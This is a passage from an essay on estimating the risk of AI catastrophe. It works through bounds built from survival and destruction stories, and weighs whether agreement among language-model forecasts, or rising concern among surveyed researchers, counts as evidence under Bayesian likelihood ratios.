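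But she does have to be right about the stories she has listed, because misjudging one can shift each result either way, while an incomplete list shifts it in a known direction. If the chance that alignment succeeds is really 20% instead of 50%, the chance that all four stories fail is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5, or 10%. Even if an unlisted fifth story would save humanity in a quarter of those cases, the risk is 7.5%, above her upper bound. The lower bound can fail too. If the takeover has a probability of 1% instead of 3%, and stories missing from her list add another 1%, the total risk is 3%.

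Dung suggests a check for such mistakes. If the lower bound is above the upper bound, at least one of the estimates must be wrong. For example, the median estimate of the researchers who reviewed Carlsmith's report was 9.15%, which is above 6.25%. Someone may have misjudged a probability, but the comparison doesn't prove it, because the two figures are based on different definitions of catastrophe. Bounds that pass the check can still be wrong. In the example with the 7.5% risk, a range from 4% to 6.25% would pass even though 7.5% lies outside it.

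Dung also expects the estimates to become more precise as people consider more scenarios. But adding survival stories narrows the range even if the stories are worthless. Ten more, each assigned a 10% chance of success if all the others fail, would lower the upper bound from 6.25% to 2.2%. If those stories could never happen, the narrower range would be further from the truth.

A more cautious forecaster could use the lowest plausible chance of success for each survival story and the lowest plausible probability for each destruction story. With 30% for each of the four survival stories, the upper bound is 0.7⁴, or 24%. If the destruction stories total at least 1.5%, the range is 1.5% to 24%. This range is much wider but more likely to contain the true risk.

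These bounds replace the reader's prior but not her likelihoods. If she thought the models' agreement had a likelihood ratio of 2, a prior between 1.5% and 24% would become a posterior between 3% and 39%. To justify that ratio, she would still have to say how the models behave in undescribed safe futures.

### Asking where the agreement came from

She may be able to answer that by looking at the models instead of the futures. Suppose the LLMs' training text determines their answers, and people would have written the same text whatever future was coming. The models are then equally likely to agree before a catastrophe, before a described alternative and before a future nobody has imagined. If that probability is t:

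P(E | C) = P(E | A) = P(E | K) = t

The likelihood ratio is 1, so the reader's probability of catastrophe stays at 10%. She doesn't need to know t, or anything about the undescribed futures except that they wouldn't have changed the text.

The inspector's test strips work the same way. If she knows that her strips are contaminated and will always give a positive result, five positive tests are no evidence about the kitchen, including whether it has problems she has never heard of. The case of Lohn's experts who read the same articles is related, but their shared evidence should still count once, whereas the argument here is that the text provides no evidence about the future at all.

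The reader doesn't have to be certain that the text alone determines the answers. Suppose there is some chance that it does, the same in every future, and that t is 0.4. Otherwise, the models behave as she assumed before, with x anywhere from 0 to 1.

| Chance that the text alone determines the answers | Catastrophe after the update if x = 0 | If x = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 21.7% | 9.4% |
| 50% | 14.3% | 9.7% |
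| 90% | 10.7% | 9.9% |
| 100% | 10% | 10% |

At 90%, her ignorance about the catchall makes a difference of less than one percentage point. She has good reason to think the models' answers don't depend on undescribed futures, though she has learned nothing more about those futures.

The weak point is the assumption that people would have written the same text in every future. Some of the text may come from experts who have studied real difficulties in controlling AI. If those difficulties make catastrophe more probable, alarming text is more probable in futures where a catastrophe happens, so a model that merely repeats the text passes on some of the experts' evidence.

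Suppose the chance that most of the text is alarming is 0.6 if a catastrophe is coming and 0.4 if a described alternative is, and the reader has no figure for the catchall. The chance that the models all forecast a catastrophe is 0.8 if most of the text is alarming and 0.2 otherwise. The likelihood of their agreement is then 0.56 for catastrophe and 0.44 for the described alternatives. For the catchall it must be between 0.2 and 0.8, because an undescribed future can affect the models only through the text. The reader's updated probability of catastrophe is between 10% and 14.7%.

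This update is small, and it disappears if she has already read enough to know that most of the text is alarming. In that case, she should judge the experts' arguments directly.

High error correlations between LLMs are consistent with a shared source, but they can't show whether that source is well informed. Changes in published opinion over time don't help much either. The median answer in the surveys of AI researchers doubled between 2023 and 2024, so the researchers were responding to something. But if that was faster progress in AI, their worry might have grown just as much in a world where AI turns out to be easy to control. The rise is evidence of catastrophe only if the researchers would probably have worried less if the danger had been smaller.
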